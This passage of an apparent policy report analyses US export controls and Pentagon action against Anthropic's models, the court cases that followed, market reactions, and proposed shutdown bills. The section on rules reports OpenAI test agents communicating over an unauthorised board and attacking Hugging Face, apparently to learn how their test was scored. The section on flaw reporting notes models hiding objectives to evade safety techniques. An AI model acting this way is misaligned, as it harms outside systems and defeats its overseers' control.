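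A threat can also matter even if nobody carries it out. For years, Congress voted annually on whether China would keep ordinary tariff rates, and it never took them away. *Policy Uncertainty, Trade, and Welfare* (Handley and Limão, 2017) estimated that ending this threat when China joined the World Trade Organization explained more than a third of the growth in China's exports to the United States from 2000 to 2005.

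None of this gives a reliable estimate for frontier AI. The field has too few developers for a statistical comparison, and their sales can grow more in three months than an ordinary manufacturer's do in several years. A general index also rises when tariffs or wars are in the news, so it cannot isolate the effect of one export letter.

### Did Anthropic lose customers?

The largest estimates of damage came from Anthropic itself. In March its finance chief, Krishna Rao, told the court that the government's actions could cost the company "multiple billions of dollars" of revenue in 2026, according to The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*. He said hundreds of millions were at risk from Pentagon-related work alone. The larger figure depended on how many customers interpreted the ban in its broadest sense. Judge Lin blocked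 Hegseth's commercial boycott later that month.

Rao was speaking for a company that wanted an injunction, though judges gave the forecast some support. Anthropic says the appeals court in Washington accepted in April that the company had documented "some potentially significant financial losses". In October the company's prospectus still said only that it "may experience material revenue losses", according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Prospectuses list almost anything that could go wrong, because investors can sue over what a company leaves out.

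Anthropic's sales grew quickly. Its revenue was running at $47 billion a year just before the June order, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5, a Mythos-class model*. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports revenue of $16.8 billion for July to September, equal to about $67 billion a year. Mowshowitz found this growth disappointingly slow and blamed stronger competition, unpopular models and Fable's rules on keeping customers' data. Sales might have grown even faster without the government's actions, but there is no comparable company against which to test this.

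The payment company Ramp tracks which American businesses pay for AI. In April, the month after the Pentagon's designation, the share paying Anthropic rose by 3.8 percentage points while OpenAI's fell, according to Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption*. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* reported that Anthropic's share rose by another 1.4 points in June, when Fable was offline for more than half the month. It reached 43.5 per cent in July. These figures make a mass departure of customers very unlikely, but they do not rule out a partial shift, because a customer that moved half its work to a rival would still count as paying Anthropic.

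Businesses took up Fable more slowly than expected after its return, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis*. Some may have worried that it would disappear again. But Fable also cost twice as much as the model below it, and the programmer Simon Willison thought Ramp's spending data supported the price explanation.

Advice to use second suppliers is much more common than evidence that companies did so. The research firm Gartner told technology managers to pay for backup options and warned them of a "trust recession". The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, told companies to find every internal tool that might call the suspended models and prepare to redirect it. It also advised them to check which staff were foreign nationals, so some of the burden fell on businesses that had no part in the dispute. In another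 note, Gartner said the immediate effect was limited because Fable had been available for only three days.

Many large companies already had a second supplier. In January the venture capital firm a16z, which invests in AI companies, reported that 81 per cent of the large companies it surveyed used models from at least three families, mostly because they wanted different models for different jobs. Having several suppliers makes a suspension easier to withstand, but also makes it harder to tell later whether a company moved work because of the government or because a rival's model was better.

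The Pentagon is the clearest case of a customer leaving Anthropic, though it ordered the move itself. It said in June that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off the company's models, according to Fortune (2026).

### Did foreign customers turn elsewhere?

Developers outside the United States quickly used the shutdown in their advertising. The day after the letter, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, which anyone can download and run. Sakana, a Japanese developer, promised "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Graylin and Rosenwasser count these and an open model from Rio de Janeiro's city government among several responses to American policy, and argue that the timing was not a coincidence.

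The shutdown probably influenced the marketing of GLM-5.2, but large models take time to train, so work on it must have begun long before Lutnick wrote his letter. Graylin and Rosenwasser also do not show that the shutdown led Singapore or the United Arab Emirates to build national AI projects on a Chinese model. The usage figures they cite describe a longer trend. On OpenRouter, a service that lets developers switch between models, Chinese open models went from under 2 per cent of traffic in late 2024 to a majority in 2026. OpenRouter's customers are unusually willing to switch, and cheap models can attract a lot of traffic without earning much.

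In June, only 5.8 per cent of American businesses that paid for AI used the platforms that Ramp treats as its best proxy for open and Chinese models, though the share was rising. No comparable public measure exists for foreign governments or companies, the customers with the most reason to worry. A ministry that decided in June to avoid American models might not sign a contract for an alternative until 2027.

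Graylin and Rosenwasser also warn that a ban on foreign nationals keeps most engineers at the leading laboratories away from their best models, because up to 70 per cent of technical employees there were born abroad. This overstates the effect, since the deemed-export rule does not cover naturalised citizens or permanent residents. Still, losing even a fifth of a research team overnight would disrupt any project, and an engineer on a temporary visa may prefer a job where a letter could not suddenly stop their work.

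### What investors and developers did

The first market reaction was small. A contract that let traders bet on Anthropic's value before its shares were on sale fell 3.7 per cent (Yellow, *Anthropic Pre-IPO Bets Slide After US Ban Hits Claude Fable 5*). Traders had only about $8.6 million staked on the contract (FeedBagel, *Anthropic pre-IPO shares drop 3.7% after US government orders shutdown*), so a few of them could have caused the whole fall.

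FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) compared forecasts from before and after the order. The central estimate of the company's value three months after listing stayed near $1.1 trillion, but the low end of the range fell from $750 billion to $627 billion, and the chance of a listing by late May 2027 fell from 88 to 78 per cent. FutureSearch expected any delay to come mainly from regulators asking Anthropic to explain the new risk in its prospectus. When Commerce lifted the controls, the low estimate recovered to about $720 billion. This matches the worked example, in which a small chance of a very bad outcome matters more than a larger chance of a temporary one.

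Anthropic listed its shares about four weeks earlier than FutureSearch's central forecast. A funding round before the order had valued the company at $965 billion (Fortune, 2026). In November it sold shares at a price above the expected range, which valued it at $1.5 trillion (Scripps News, *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share*, 2026). The sale raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026), and the shares opened 34 per cent above the sale price (Euronews, *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut*, 2026).

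Anthropic's prospectus warned investors that export controls could return and that the company might face "disproportionate regulatory action", according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*. It also warned that customers might delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts because of the Pentagon dispute, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*. Investors either thought these political risks were small or thought the likely profits justified them. They might have paid more for the same company without the risks.

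Spending on AI also continued to grow. Graylin and Rosenwasser put the largest cloud companies' AI infrastructure spending at roughly $725 billion for 2026 and cite projections of more than $1 trillion in total capital spending for 2027. Mowshowitz estimates Anthropic's own commitments to buy computing power at about $800 billion. This growth can be consistent with the theory, because expected profits are very large, a company that waits may lose its place to a rival, and the owner of a data centre can switch it to another model. It is harder to see what happened to smaller developers, because these figures would not include a start-up that never raised its first billion dollars because investors feared an export letter.

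Developers have so far kept releasing models, despite predictions that they would hold back. In June David Linthicum, a cloud-computing analyst, told Fortune (2026) that the government's approach could have a "chilling effect" on research and that OpenAI might hesitate over its next model. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at officials' request, then launched it fully in July. According to a news report quoted by Willison, the full launch lifted the company's sluggish sales. Anthropic released another model, Opus 5, on 24 July, less than a month after the controls ended. Linthicum also expected the June dispute to end within 48 hours and recur six weeks later. It lasted 18 days, and in October Anthropic's prospectus still described new export controls as a risk.

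The known changes to developers' plans mostly concern how they release models. Officials now see Anthropic's models earlier, and the company's filters block more harmless work. Nobody has identified a frontier model that a developer cancelled because of government action, although a company would have little reason to announce such a cancellation.

### Would a company report a flaw?

In the worked example, a developer discovers a way to bypass its model's safeguards and can fix the flaw within days. If telling the government carries a 30 per cent chance of an 18-day suspension, the expected loss is $108 million. If the developer says nothing, it faces a 10 per cent chance that somebody else reports the flaw first and the same suspension follows, for an expected loss of $36 million. The developer therefore expects to lose less by staying silent, even if it intends to fix the flaw.

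Officials could encourage disclosure by promising developers time for repairs before any suspension order. If that cut the chance of a suspension after a voluntary report to 5 per cent, the expected cost of disclosure would be only $18 million. Officials could also punish concealment, but with these figures the fine would have to exceed $720 million to deter it. A promise of repair time has the weakness that Kydland and Prescott described, because officials who learn of a serious flaw have a strong reason to break the promise and act at once.

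Aviation has partly solved this problem. American pilots can report their mistakes to NASA, which removes their names, and the aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. But a pilot's mistake is usually over by the time it is reported. Attackers can keep using a flaw in a model until it is repaired, so no responsible official could promise to ignore an unrepaired flaw.

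Money is not developers' only motive. They may report a flaw because they don't want anyone to get hurt, or because hiding it would ruin them if it led to an attack. Amazon took its finding about Fable to the White House even though Anthropic had provided more than half of Amazon's record profit in the previous quarter, according to Fortune. But Amazon may not have expected a worldwide shutdown. The next company to find a flaw in a partner's model will know that a shutdown is possible, and developers may think harder about which partners they let test their products.

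Nobody publishes a count of the flaws companies reported before and after June, so it is unknown whether they now share less. Anthropic has promised to share more, but it made that promise while trying to get its models back.

Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that its models had become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, Nolan reported. The disclosure was awkward a few months after a shutdown over safeguards, but securities law made silence risky. A general warning to investors cannot replace a detailed report, because it gives a government tester nothing to reproduce.

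### Do officials trust a company that argues back?

Officials have reasons to be wary. A company with billions of dollars at stake will probably dispute a finding whether or not it is correct, so officials learn little from the denial. Anthropic's first public statement about Fable also left out the exploit code. A company can gain more trust by giving the government tests it can repeat, as Anthropic says it did with its improved safeguards.

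The Pentagon went further and treated the argument itself as a danger, citing "hostility in negotiations" in its risk memo. Anthropic replied in court that during the negotiations the Pentagon had never raised a concern that the company might disrupt the military by technical means. The two courts disagreed about whether the Pentagon's fears were reasonable.

The Pentagon is entitled to consider whether it can work with a supplier. But if officials count disagreement as evidence of risk, companies will learn to accept findings they know are wrong, and officials will lose an easy way to discover their own mistakes. That would hurt the government most in secret tests, where the developer may be the only outsider who knows enough to spot an error.

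Hegseth showed little interest in rebuilding trust when he posted, two days after the June letter, that the Pentagon had thrown Anthropic out "forever". A company that believes him has no reason to make concessions to the Pentagon, though it still has good reason to cooperate with Commerce, which lifted its controls within three weeks.

According to Stanciuc, Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus that its public positions could bring investigations, selective enforcement, or worse treatment over contracts and staff visas, but says it expects to keep speaking out on AI policy. By Mowshowitz's count, the company had $131 billion on hand before its shares went on sale. A developer that depended on one federal contract could not risk being so outspoken.

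## What can the courts prevent?

A developer can sue over an official's decision. A judge can cancel the decision if the official broke a statute or violated the Constitution, but not merely because it was unwise. How much this protects a developer depends largely on which tool the government used, because Congress has exempted export controls from the review that covers most other agency decisions.

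### Bad reasons and false reasons

Most suits against federal agencies use the Administrative Procedure Act, which requires judges to set aside decisions that are "arbitrary" or "capricious". The leading case, *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), arose after Ronald Reagan's new administration cancelled a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts, because it expected carmakers to fit belts that people could detach. The Supreme Court ruled that officials should at least have considered requiring airbags. Under the *State Farm* test, an agency may not rely on factors that Congress did not intend, ignore an important part of the problem, or give an explanation that contradicts its evidence or is simply implausible.

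An agency can reverse its policy and still pass the test. In *FCC v. Fox* (2009) the Court said that an agency need not prove its new policy is better than the old one, but must acknowledge the change and consider people who had relied on the old policy.

The leading case on pretext is *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019). Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross wanted the census to ask about citizenship, and said the Justice Department needed the answers to enforce voting rights. The evidence showed that he had wanted the question from early in his tenure and his staff then looked for a department to request it. The Court thought Ross could have added the question for a genuine reason, but it sent the decision back to the Commerce Department because the reason he gave was contrived.

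Courts still allow officials to prefer an outcome before the paperwork begins. In *Biden v. Texas* (2022), the Supreme Court accepted an agency's decision made after six weeks of reconsideration. Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California contrasted this with the conduct of the Pentagon, which wrote its case against Anthropic one business day after Hegseth ordered the result.

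### Punishing speech

A company that alleges retaliation under the First Amendment must show that the Constitution protected its speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for that response. The government can then defend itself by proving that it would have done the same without the speech, not merely that it could have.

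*Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996) extended this protection to government contractors. A Kansas rubbish collector brought the case after he criticised the county's commissioners and lost his contract. Judges give the government more leeway when it acts as a customer, and they weigh the contractor's speech against the agency's need to run its operations. Lin thought the campaign against Anthropic went far beyond a customer's decision.

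Retaliation is harder to prove when officials keep their hostility out of the order itself. In a 2026 case that Lin discusses, a federal employees' union sued over an executive order, and the Ninth Circuit found that hostile remarks in an accompanying sheet of talking points did not prove retaliation. The order contained no such language and had a plausible security purpose. Trump and Hegseth, by contrast, put their hostility to Anthropic in the orders themselves. A more discreet administration could take the same actions against a company and leave much less evidence.

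Officials can also try to silence someone by pressuring a third party. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission with no power to ban books told distributors which ones it found objectionable and reminded them that it could recommend prosecutions. The Supreme Court treated this as censorship. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the National Rifle Association alleged that New York's financial regulator had offered to overlook an insurer's other violations if the insurer stopped doing business with gun groups. The Court unanimously let the case proceed. It said that officials may criticise and persuade, but may not use threats to use their powers to punish or suppress speech.

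These cases clearly apply if an official tells a cloud provider to drop a developer because of its chief executive's essays. They apply less clearly to a request to delay releasing a model that writes attack code, because courts have not settled whether releasing a model is speech. Kessler's remark to Congress about BIS's "tools" would help a developer show that it took a request as a threat, but it would still have to show that the official was trying to suppress speech.

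### Legal power and a fair hearing

A company can also argue that an official had no power to act. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War because neither Congress nor the Constitution had authorised it. Since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), judges have generally had to interpret statutes themselves instead of accepting an agency's reasonable reading.

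Claims against a president are harder to win. Anthropic argued that Trump had no power to order every agency to stop using its products, but it mentioned procurement statutes only in passing. Judge Lin rejected the claim, citing a Supreme Court ruling that a president who exceeds a statute does not automatically violate the Constitution. She could still stop the agencies from carrying out the order, because it was retaliatory and Anthropic had received no hearing.

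The right to a hearing comes from the Due Process Clause. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), judges weigh what the company stands to lose, the risk of a mistake and the value of extra safeguards, and the government's reasons for avoiding those safeguards. President Obama ordered a Chinese-owned company to sell wind farms near a Navy site in Oregon. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled that the government should have shown the company the unclassified evidence and given it a chance to respond.

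Damage to its reputation entitles a company to a hearing only if the government has also taken away something to which the company had a legal right, such as the chance to compete for contracts. A company that wins only on procedure may gain little at first. Hesai, which the Pentagon had listed as a Chinese military company, won its appeal in August 2026, but the judges left it on the list while the Pentagon reconsidered.

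### Deference, secrecy and proof

*Trump v. Hawaii* (2018) is the case usually cited for deferring to the government on national security. Trump had called for a ban on Muslims entering the United States, and as president he restricted entry from several mostly Muslim countries. The Supreme Court upheld the restrictions by five votes to four because a security purpose unrelated to religious hostility could reasonably explain them. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote both this opinion and the census decision a year later. In the census case an agency had to justify itself under the Administrative Procedure Act, while the travel case concerned a president's broad power over who enters the country. So a developer would usually rather sue an agency over a contract than a president over foreign affairs.

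Judges have disagreed about how much to defer to Hegseth on security. At the appeal hearing in May, two of the three judges questioned whether they could second-guess him at all, Bloomberg Government reported. They later upheld his exclusion of Anthropic, citing the need for "more deference" on security assessments, according to CCIA. Lin answered a similar argument by citing a Supreme Court warning that security concerns "do not warrant abdication of the judicial role."

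Secret evidence makes a challenge even harder. In export cases, BIS rules allow the government to show classified information to the judge alone. The company's lawyers then cannot point out that a test used an outdated model or that the attack code was already public. The Pentagon did not need this secrecy in its dispute with Anthropic, and filed its whole record publicly.

Informal pressure is difficult to prove even when officials leave a written record. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), two states and five social-media users alleged that federal officials had pushed platforms to delete posts about Covid and elections. They had thousands of pages of messages, but the Supreme Court ruled that they lacked standing to sue, which requires a personal injury that a court can trace to the defendant and remedy. The platforms had their own reasons for deleting posts, and the plaintiffs could not show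 which deletions the officials had caused. A customer who sued over the limited release of GPT-5.6 would face the same problem, because OpenAI might have chosen a cautious launch anyway.

### What survives the export exemption?

Congress exempted export controls from the Administrative Procedure Act's requirements for public comment and its provisions for judicial review (50 U.S.C. § 4821). The National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) described a similar exemption in the export law of the time.

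A company that receives an export letter therefore cannot use the Act to argue that Commerce gave poor reasons, skipped public comment or ignored a milder remedy. The census precedent is no help either, since it also rests on the Act. The company has three options left:

- It can argue that Commerce violated the Constitution, for example by punishing its speech. A due process claim is harder, because the Supreme Court held long ago that nobody has a vested right to trade with foreign countries. The June letter also affected engineers and customers inside the United States, which would strengthen such a claim.
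- It can argue that Commerce acted *ultra vires*, meaning beyond its legal powers.
- It can contest a penalty. The exemption does not remove the right to a hearing before Commerce imposes a civil fine. But the company would first have to disobey the letter, and a person who wilfully breaks export law can go to prison for up to 20 years.

An *ultra vires* claim is much harder to win than an ordinary argument about what a statute means. The challenger must show that the agency plainly broke a "clear and mandatory" statutory limit, not just that it made a routine mistake in reading the statute. Katsas (2022) explained this test in *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Gina Raimondo*, four years before he wrote the decision against Anthropic. Commerce had barred a Xinjiang textile company from receiving American exports because of alleged forced labour. The company pointed out that the statute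 directs Commerce to list foreign threats connected with weapons, terrorism, military programmes and critical infrastructure, and does not mention human rights. Katsas answered that the statute did not forbid listing companies for other reasons, and that a catch-all clause let the secretary take "any other action" necessary to carry out the law.

FedEx lost a similar case that month over rules that made it liable for packages it did not know were illegal. According to Midpage, a legal research service, FedEx had also made a due process claim but dropped it after losing in the lower court.

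These precedents would have made the June letter harder to challenge. Some of the best arguments that using a model is not an export rest on BIS's own regulations and its opinions about cloud software, but Katsas doubted that breaking a regulation could count as *ultra vires* at all. A better argument might be that Lutnick skipped the statute's interagency and public-notice process, if he did. Commerce would reply that the statute also allows interim controls.

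The exemption protects capricious decisions from legal challenge more than it protects politicised ones. A developer can still sue if Commerce punished it for its opinions, but it has no ordinary way to challenge Commerce for treating a similar model differently or changing its mind without giving reasons. It could claim a violation of constitutional equal protection, but it would have to show that the difference in treatment had no rational basis, and Commerce could answer that Mythos was the more capable model.

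In other areas of national security, legal opinion is moving towards more judicial review. Donohue (2026) finds that courts have narrowed the Administrative Procedure Act's exception for foreign affairs, and expects the Act to cover more security decisions. The State Department took the opposite position in 2025, declaring that all federal efforts to control international trade fall within that exception. Trade lawyers said judges would ultimately decide whether they do, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Notice Removing Trade From APA Review Ultimately Subject to Court Review* (2025). But judges can narrow a vague exception more easily than they can ignore § 4821, which names the sections of the Act that do not apply.

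### How reviewable is each tool?

| Tool | Best route to court | Main obstacle | How reviewable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export letter | A constitutional or *ultra vires* claim | The § 4821 exemption | Weakly |
| Exclusion from contracts | The exclusion statute, ordinary review and constitutional claims | Deference on security | The most reviewable of the five |
| Voluntary test | A retaliation claim, if officials punish a refusal for its message | A test result has no legal effect by itself | Barely, until an agency acts on the result |
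| Share purchase | A shareholder's suit over the agency's authority, as at Intel | The company agreed, and rivals may lack standing | Partly, but largely untested |
| Private request | A coercion claim under the First Amendment | Proof of a threat, and doubt about whether releasing a model is speech | Barely |

Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a judge normally reviews only a final action with legal consequences. Lin held that Hegseth's social media post met this test because it told contractors, without qualification, to stop doing business with Anthropic. If the NSA tells a developer that its model has crossed a secret threshold, the developer can still release the model, so a judge may have nothing to cancel. That could change if a department later refused to consider the developer for contracts because of the result.

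Selling shares to the government is also difficult to challenge, in this case because the company has signed an agreement. Other shareholders can say that the deal reduced the value of their shares, but a competitor would have to show that it lost something specific, such as a licence, because officials favoured the company that the government partly owned.

### When a ruling comes too late

Lin issued her first injunction for Anthropic 17 days after the company sued. If Anthropic had challenged the June export letter on the evening it arrived, and a judge had worked equally fast, the ruling would have come on 29 June, one day before Commerce lifted the controls. Legion, the legal-technology company that did sue, filed on the 11th day of the 18-day shutdown.

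Final judgments take much longer. Lin's took 171 days and the D.C. Circuit's 200, although the appeals court had agreed to hurry. Even the *Youngstown* ruling, in a wartime emergency, came 55 days after Truman seized the mills. A judge can freeze a government order within days by issuing a temporary restraining order, but the company must first show that it will probably win and that waiting would cause irreparable harm. Showing that it will probably win is very difficult under the *ultra vires* test.

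A case can also become moot, meaning the judge has nothing left to decide, but the government cannot always end a lawsuit by withdrawing its order. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), officials had taken a man off the No Fly List while his case was under way, and the Supreme Court let him continue because the government had not shown that it wouldn't put him back on the list. Legion could have argued similarly that BIS remained free to send another letter, but it dropped the suit.

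A company that wins in court late rarely recovers its lost sales, because the Administrative Procedure Act does not allow damages. The government can at least return the money that importers paid in Trump's emergency tariffs, but those importers have still had to wait. The Court of International Trade ordered refunds in April 2026, more than a year after the first of those tariffs, and the government's appeal was still pending in June, according to International Trade Insights (2026).

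### Why a company might not sue

Anthropic sued the Pentagon after the department had cut ties with it, but did not sue Commerce, which could restore access to its models. Rozenshtein noted that both sides wanted a quick settlement. A lawsuit would have made a settlement harder to reach, and Anthropic would still have needed Commerce's cooperation for its next model.

Sometimes the only company able to sue over an arrangement also benefits from it. Nvidia and AMD were best placed to challenge the revenue-sharing deal on chip sales to China, but they also wanted the export licences.

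In 2025 several large law firms faced a similar choice when Trump issued or threatened orders restricting their access to government buildings and business. Four firms sued, and all four won in the district courts. Nine others made deals, promising about $940 million of free legal work between them. The firms that made deals knew the law well and could afford to fight, so their decisions suggest that a good chance of winning is not always enough reason to sue. Clients with federal business might leave during the case, and a judge cannot restore a firm's good relations with officials afterwards.

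Other people can take on some of the risk. The D.C. Circuit's docket lists a brief supporting Anthropic from employees of OpenAI and Google, who signed in their personal capacities. Trade associations also filed briefs, which let their members object without putting their own names first. Associations can also sue on behalf of their members, but they usually have to show that at least one member has been harmed.

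### The case for judicial restraint

Suppose a judge had received two sworn statements about Fable three days after the June letter. A government scientist says attackers could use the bypass against hospitals, and an Anthropic engineer says other models can already do the same. If the judge wrongly restores the model, nobody can recall the attack code it writes, whereas if she wrongly leaves it off, the company loses money and its customers lose a useful tool. She has no staff who can test the model, and she sees only the intelligence the government chooses to show her. Voters can remove a president who fails to prevent an attack, but they can't remove a federal judge, who serves for life.

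Thayer (2026) wrote *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* for the America First Policy Institute, which supports the administration. He agreed with Lin that officials cannot end judicial review by invoking national security, but thought she gave too little weight to the uncertainty a commander faces when a supplier keeps control over lawful military uses of its product. Some critics of the present system also want to preserve officials' discretion. Moloney (2025) defends BIS's authority to respond to new threats but criticises its listings of foreign companies as often slow and opaque.

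These are good reasons for judges not to set the safety threshold for a model. But much of Lin's work needed no technical knowledge. For example, Pentagon rules required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, and Lin found that it had instead come from Emil Michael, who was negotiating the contract.

The lawsuit also helped correct the Pentagon's mistaken claim about mid-battle interference. Michael repeated the claim in a statement to the court on 17 March but left it out of his next statement a week later.

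Relying on voters works best when they can see what officials did, as they could when Trump himself announced his ban on Anthropic. Voters cannot assess a secret test result or a telephone call they never hear about, and judges are also unlikely to see either.

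## Could rules make intervention predictable without making it too slow?

In July 2026 Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models, disclosed that an AI agent had broken into its systems. The following week OpenAI said the agent was its own. Cyber Daily reported that OpenAI had been testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model on a hacking benchmark, and had made them less likely to refuse such work. METR, an independent evaluator, found in its *Brief independent investigation* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test was scored. OpenAI and two outside firms published reports in August, but OpenAI had still not disclosed everything, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging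 Face*.

### The case for discretion

Legislators have to guess what will go wrong when they write a statute. Two days after OpenAI's announcement, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives. It would let the Homeland Security secretary order a shutdown after a "covered incident", but the definition excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were taking a test. The draft is dated 13 July, so its sponsors had probably settled the wording before they knew whose agents were responsible. They could answer that agents inside another company's servers were no longer in a test, but OpenAI's lawyers could dispute that while the attack continued. An official with broad discretion could act without settling that point first.

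Secrecy is another reason for discretion. If an intelligence agency intercepts a message showing that a foreign group plans to exploit a flaw that night, a public explanation could reveal how the agency found out. The official may also have to act before anyone can finish a proper test.

But discretion makes it hard to tell whether officials treat similar companies alike. In June Commerce restricted Anthropic's models over a bypass that had caused no publicly known attack. In July OpenAI's agents attacked another company, but Commerce sent OpenAI no export letter, as far as is publicly known. There may be good reasons for the difference, since one of the OpenAI models was not on sale and an export control does not stop a company from running a model in its own laboratory. No law required Commerce to explain its decisions, so outsiders can only guess at the reasons.

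A wrongful restriction also takes a tool away from people who defend networks and, as Rasser argues, pushes foreign customers towards cheaper Chinese models.

### Two ways to be wrong

Drug regulators have long faced this trade-off. If they approve a dangerous drug, its victims can be identified and their families can sue, whereas patients who die waiting for a good drug may never know that it could have saved them. Officials who fear blame may therefore be too cautious. With AI, investors and competition with China push officials to be less cautious.

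Suppose someone reports that a model will write working attack code for strangers. If the report is right, an attack costing $2 billion will follow within three days unless somebody stops it. Shutting the model down for those three days costs the developer and its customers $100 million, whether or not the report is right. A shutdown is therefore worthwhile if the chance that the report is right exceeds 5 per cent ($100 million ÷ $2 billion).

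Officials should therefore sometimes act on weak evidence. But if every report only just met the threshold for a shutdown, about 19 in 20 shutdowns would be mistakes, and customers would start looking for a more reliable supplier.

A full shutdown is harder to justify when a milder remedy is available. Suppose the developer can block hacking requests from unverified customers for $10 million, and this would prevent the attack nine times in ten. A full shutdown would then cost $90 million more and remove only the remaining tenth of the risk, so it is worth the extra cost only if the report has at least a 45 per cent chance of being right. A sensible law would accept weak evidence for a short, narrow restriction. For a long or general one, it would demand much better evidence, which a day of testing can often provide.

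### Six designs

The main House bill is the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Three Republicans and three Democrats, led by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, introduced it on 23 July. One of the Republicans, Erin Houchin, cited the OpenAI break-out in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). The sponsors want a single national standard to replace state rules, which would suit large developers. In September, sources told Gold that only a different bill, still being prepared in the Senate, had a chance before 2027 (*Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, 2026).

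Anthropic has written its own draft, which Politico published on 16 October. The company has an interest in making a shutdown difficult, since it has already been through one. Rasser works for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank founded by Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt. The group wants America to stay ahead of China in technology, but Rasser says his views are his own.

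The table compares these proposals with the state laws in California, New York and Illinois and with the EU's AI Act.

| Design | Trigger | Who decides | Evidence | Time limit | Remedies | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's draft | Foreseeable, imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | Commerce must persuade the judge, who owes it no deference | None reported | A court order blocking release or use | Higher courts |
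| FRONTIER Act | The same scale of harm, present or impending | The commerce secretary | A preliminary determination, then a written finding | 45 days, then 90 days at a time | Anything from limiting one use to a full stop | A hearing at Commerce; a court only after a final order |
| AI Kill Switch Act | An incident that has already happened | The Homeland Security secretary | No stated standard | None | Proportionate steps, from suspending one account to a shutdown | The same secretary, or the D.C. Circuit |
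| Rasser's proposal | A credible, acute threat | A new agency | A 72-hour review, then independent validation | A written decision within 30 days, or the order lapses | A ladder from a patch to an emergency order | The courts |
| State laws | Mainly a missed disclosure, report or audit | State officials and courts | Proof of a breach | Deadlines for reports, not for shutdowns | Mainly fines | State courts |
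| EU AI Act | A breach of the Act, or a serious risk across the EU | The European Commission | For risk measures, a "serious and substantiated concern" | None fixed | Restriction, withdrawal, recall and fines | EU courts |

### Should officials have to ask a judge first?

Under Anthropic's draft bill, Commerce would have to petition a federal court to block a model, and no other agency or official could suspend one, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. The judge would have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that supported California's law, complains that the draft does not tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model on. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the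 bill might make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is today.

Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the power to halt a model needs protection against abuse, but that the standard for using it should not be so high that nobody ever does. He compared the draft bill with how courts handle urgent workplace dangers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, wants stricter regulation and thinks the comparison fails because an AI accident may be impossible to undo. He wants officials to take a model down first and argue about it afterwards.

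A judge can issue a temporary order within hours, so having to go to court need not delay intervention much. It is harder to prove an imminent catastrophe in detail on the first day, when the best evidence may be one tester's notes. On the invented figures above, a 5 per cent chance of an attack would justify a three-day shutdown, but no judge would accept it as proof that a catastrophe was imminent.

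The draft may also protect developers less than Anthropic hopes. Cimino said it would not replace the government's other national-security powers or export controls. If so, Commerce could lose in court and send an export letter the next day. That is hard to reconcile with Stanciuc's account of a ban on suspensions by anyone else, and the promised rewrite would need to resolve the conflict.

The FRONTIER Act takes the opposite approach by letting the commerce secretary issue a provisional order immediately, on a preliminary determination, and make the full written finding later. Before acting, the secretary would have to let the developer respond and repair the fault, unless he explained in writing why there was no time. Every order would have to describe the danger, the restriction and the conditions for lifting it.

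The order would lapse within 45 days unless the secretary replaced it with a final one. A final order would last 90 days, and he could renew it only with a new finding based on current facts. He would have to send each order to Congress within three days and publish the final ones, with secrets removed.

The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over an action that bypassed it. This would be a more credible commitment than the disclaimer in the June testing order because it would be in a statute. But it would cover only restrictions based on imminent catastrophic risk. An official who wanted to avoid the procedure could instead cite concerns about foreign military intelligence, as Lutnick did in June, and the developer would have to prove that this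 was a pretext.

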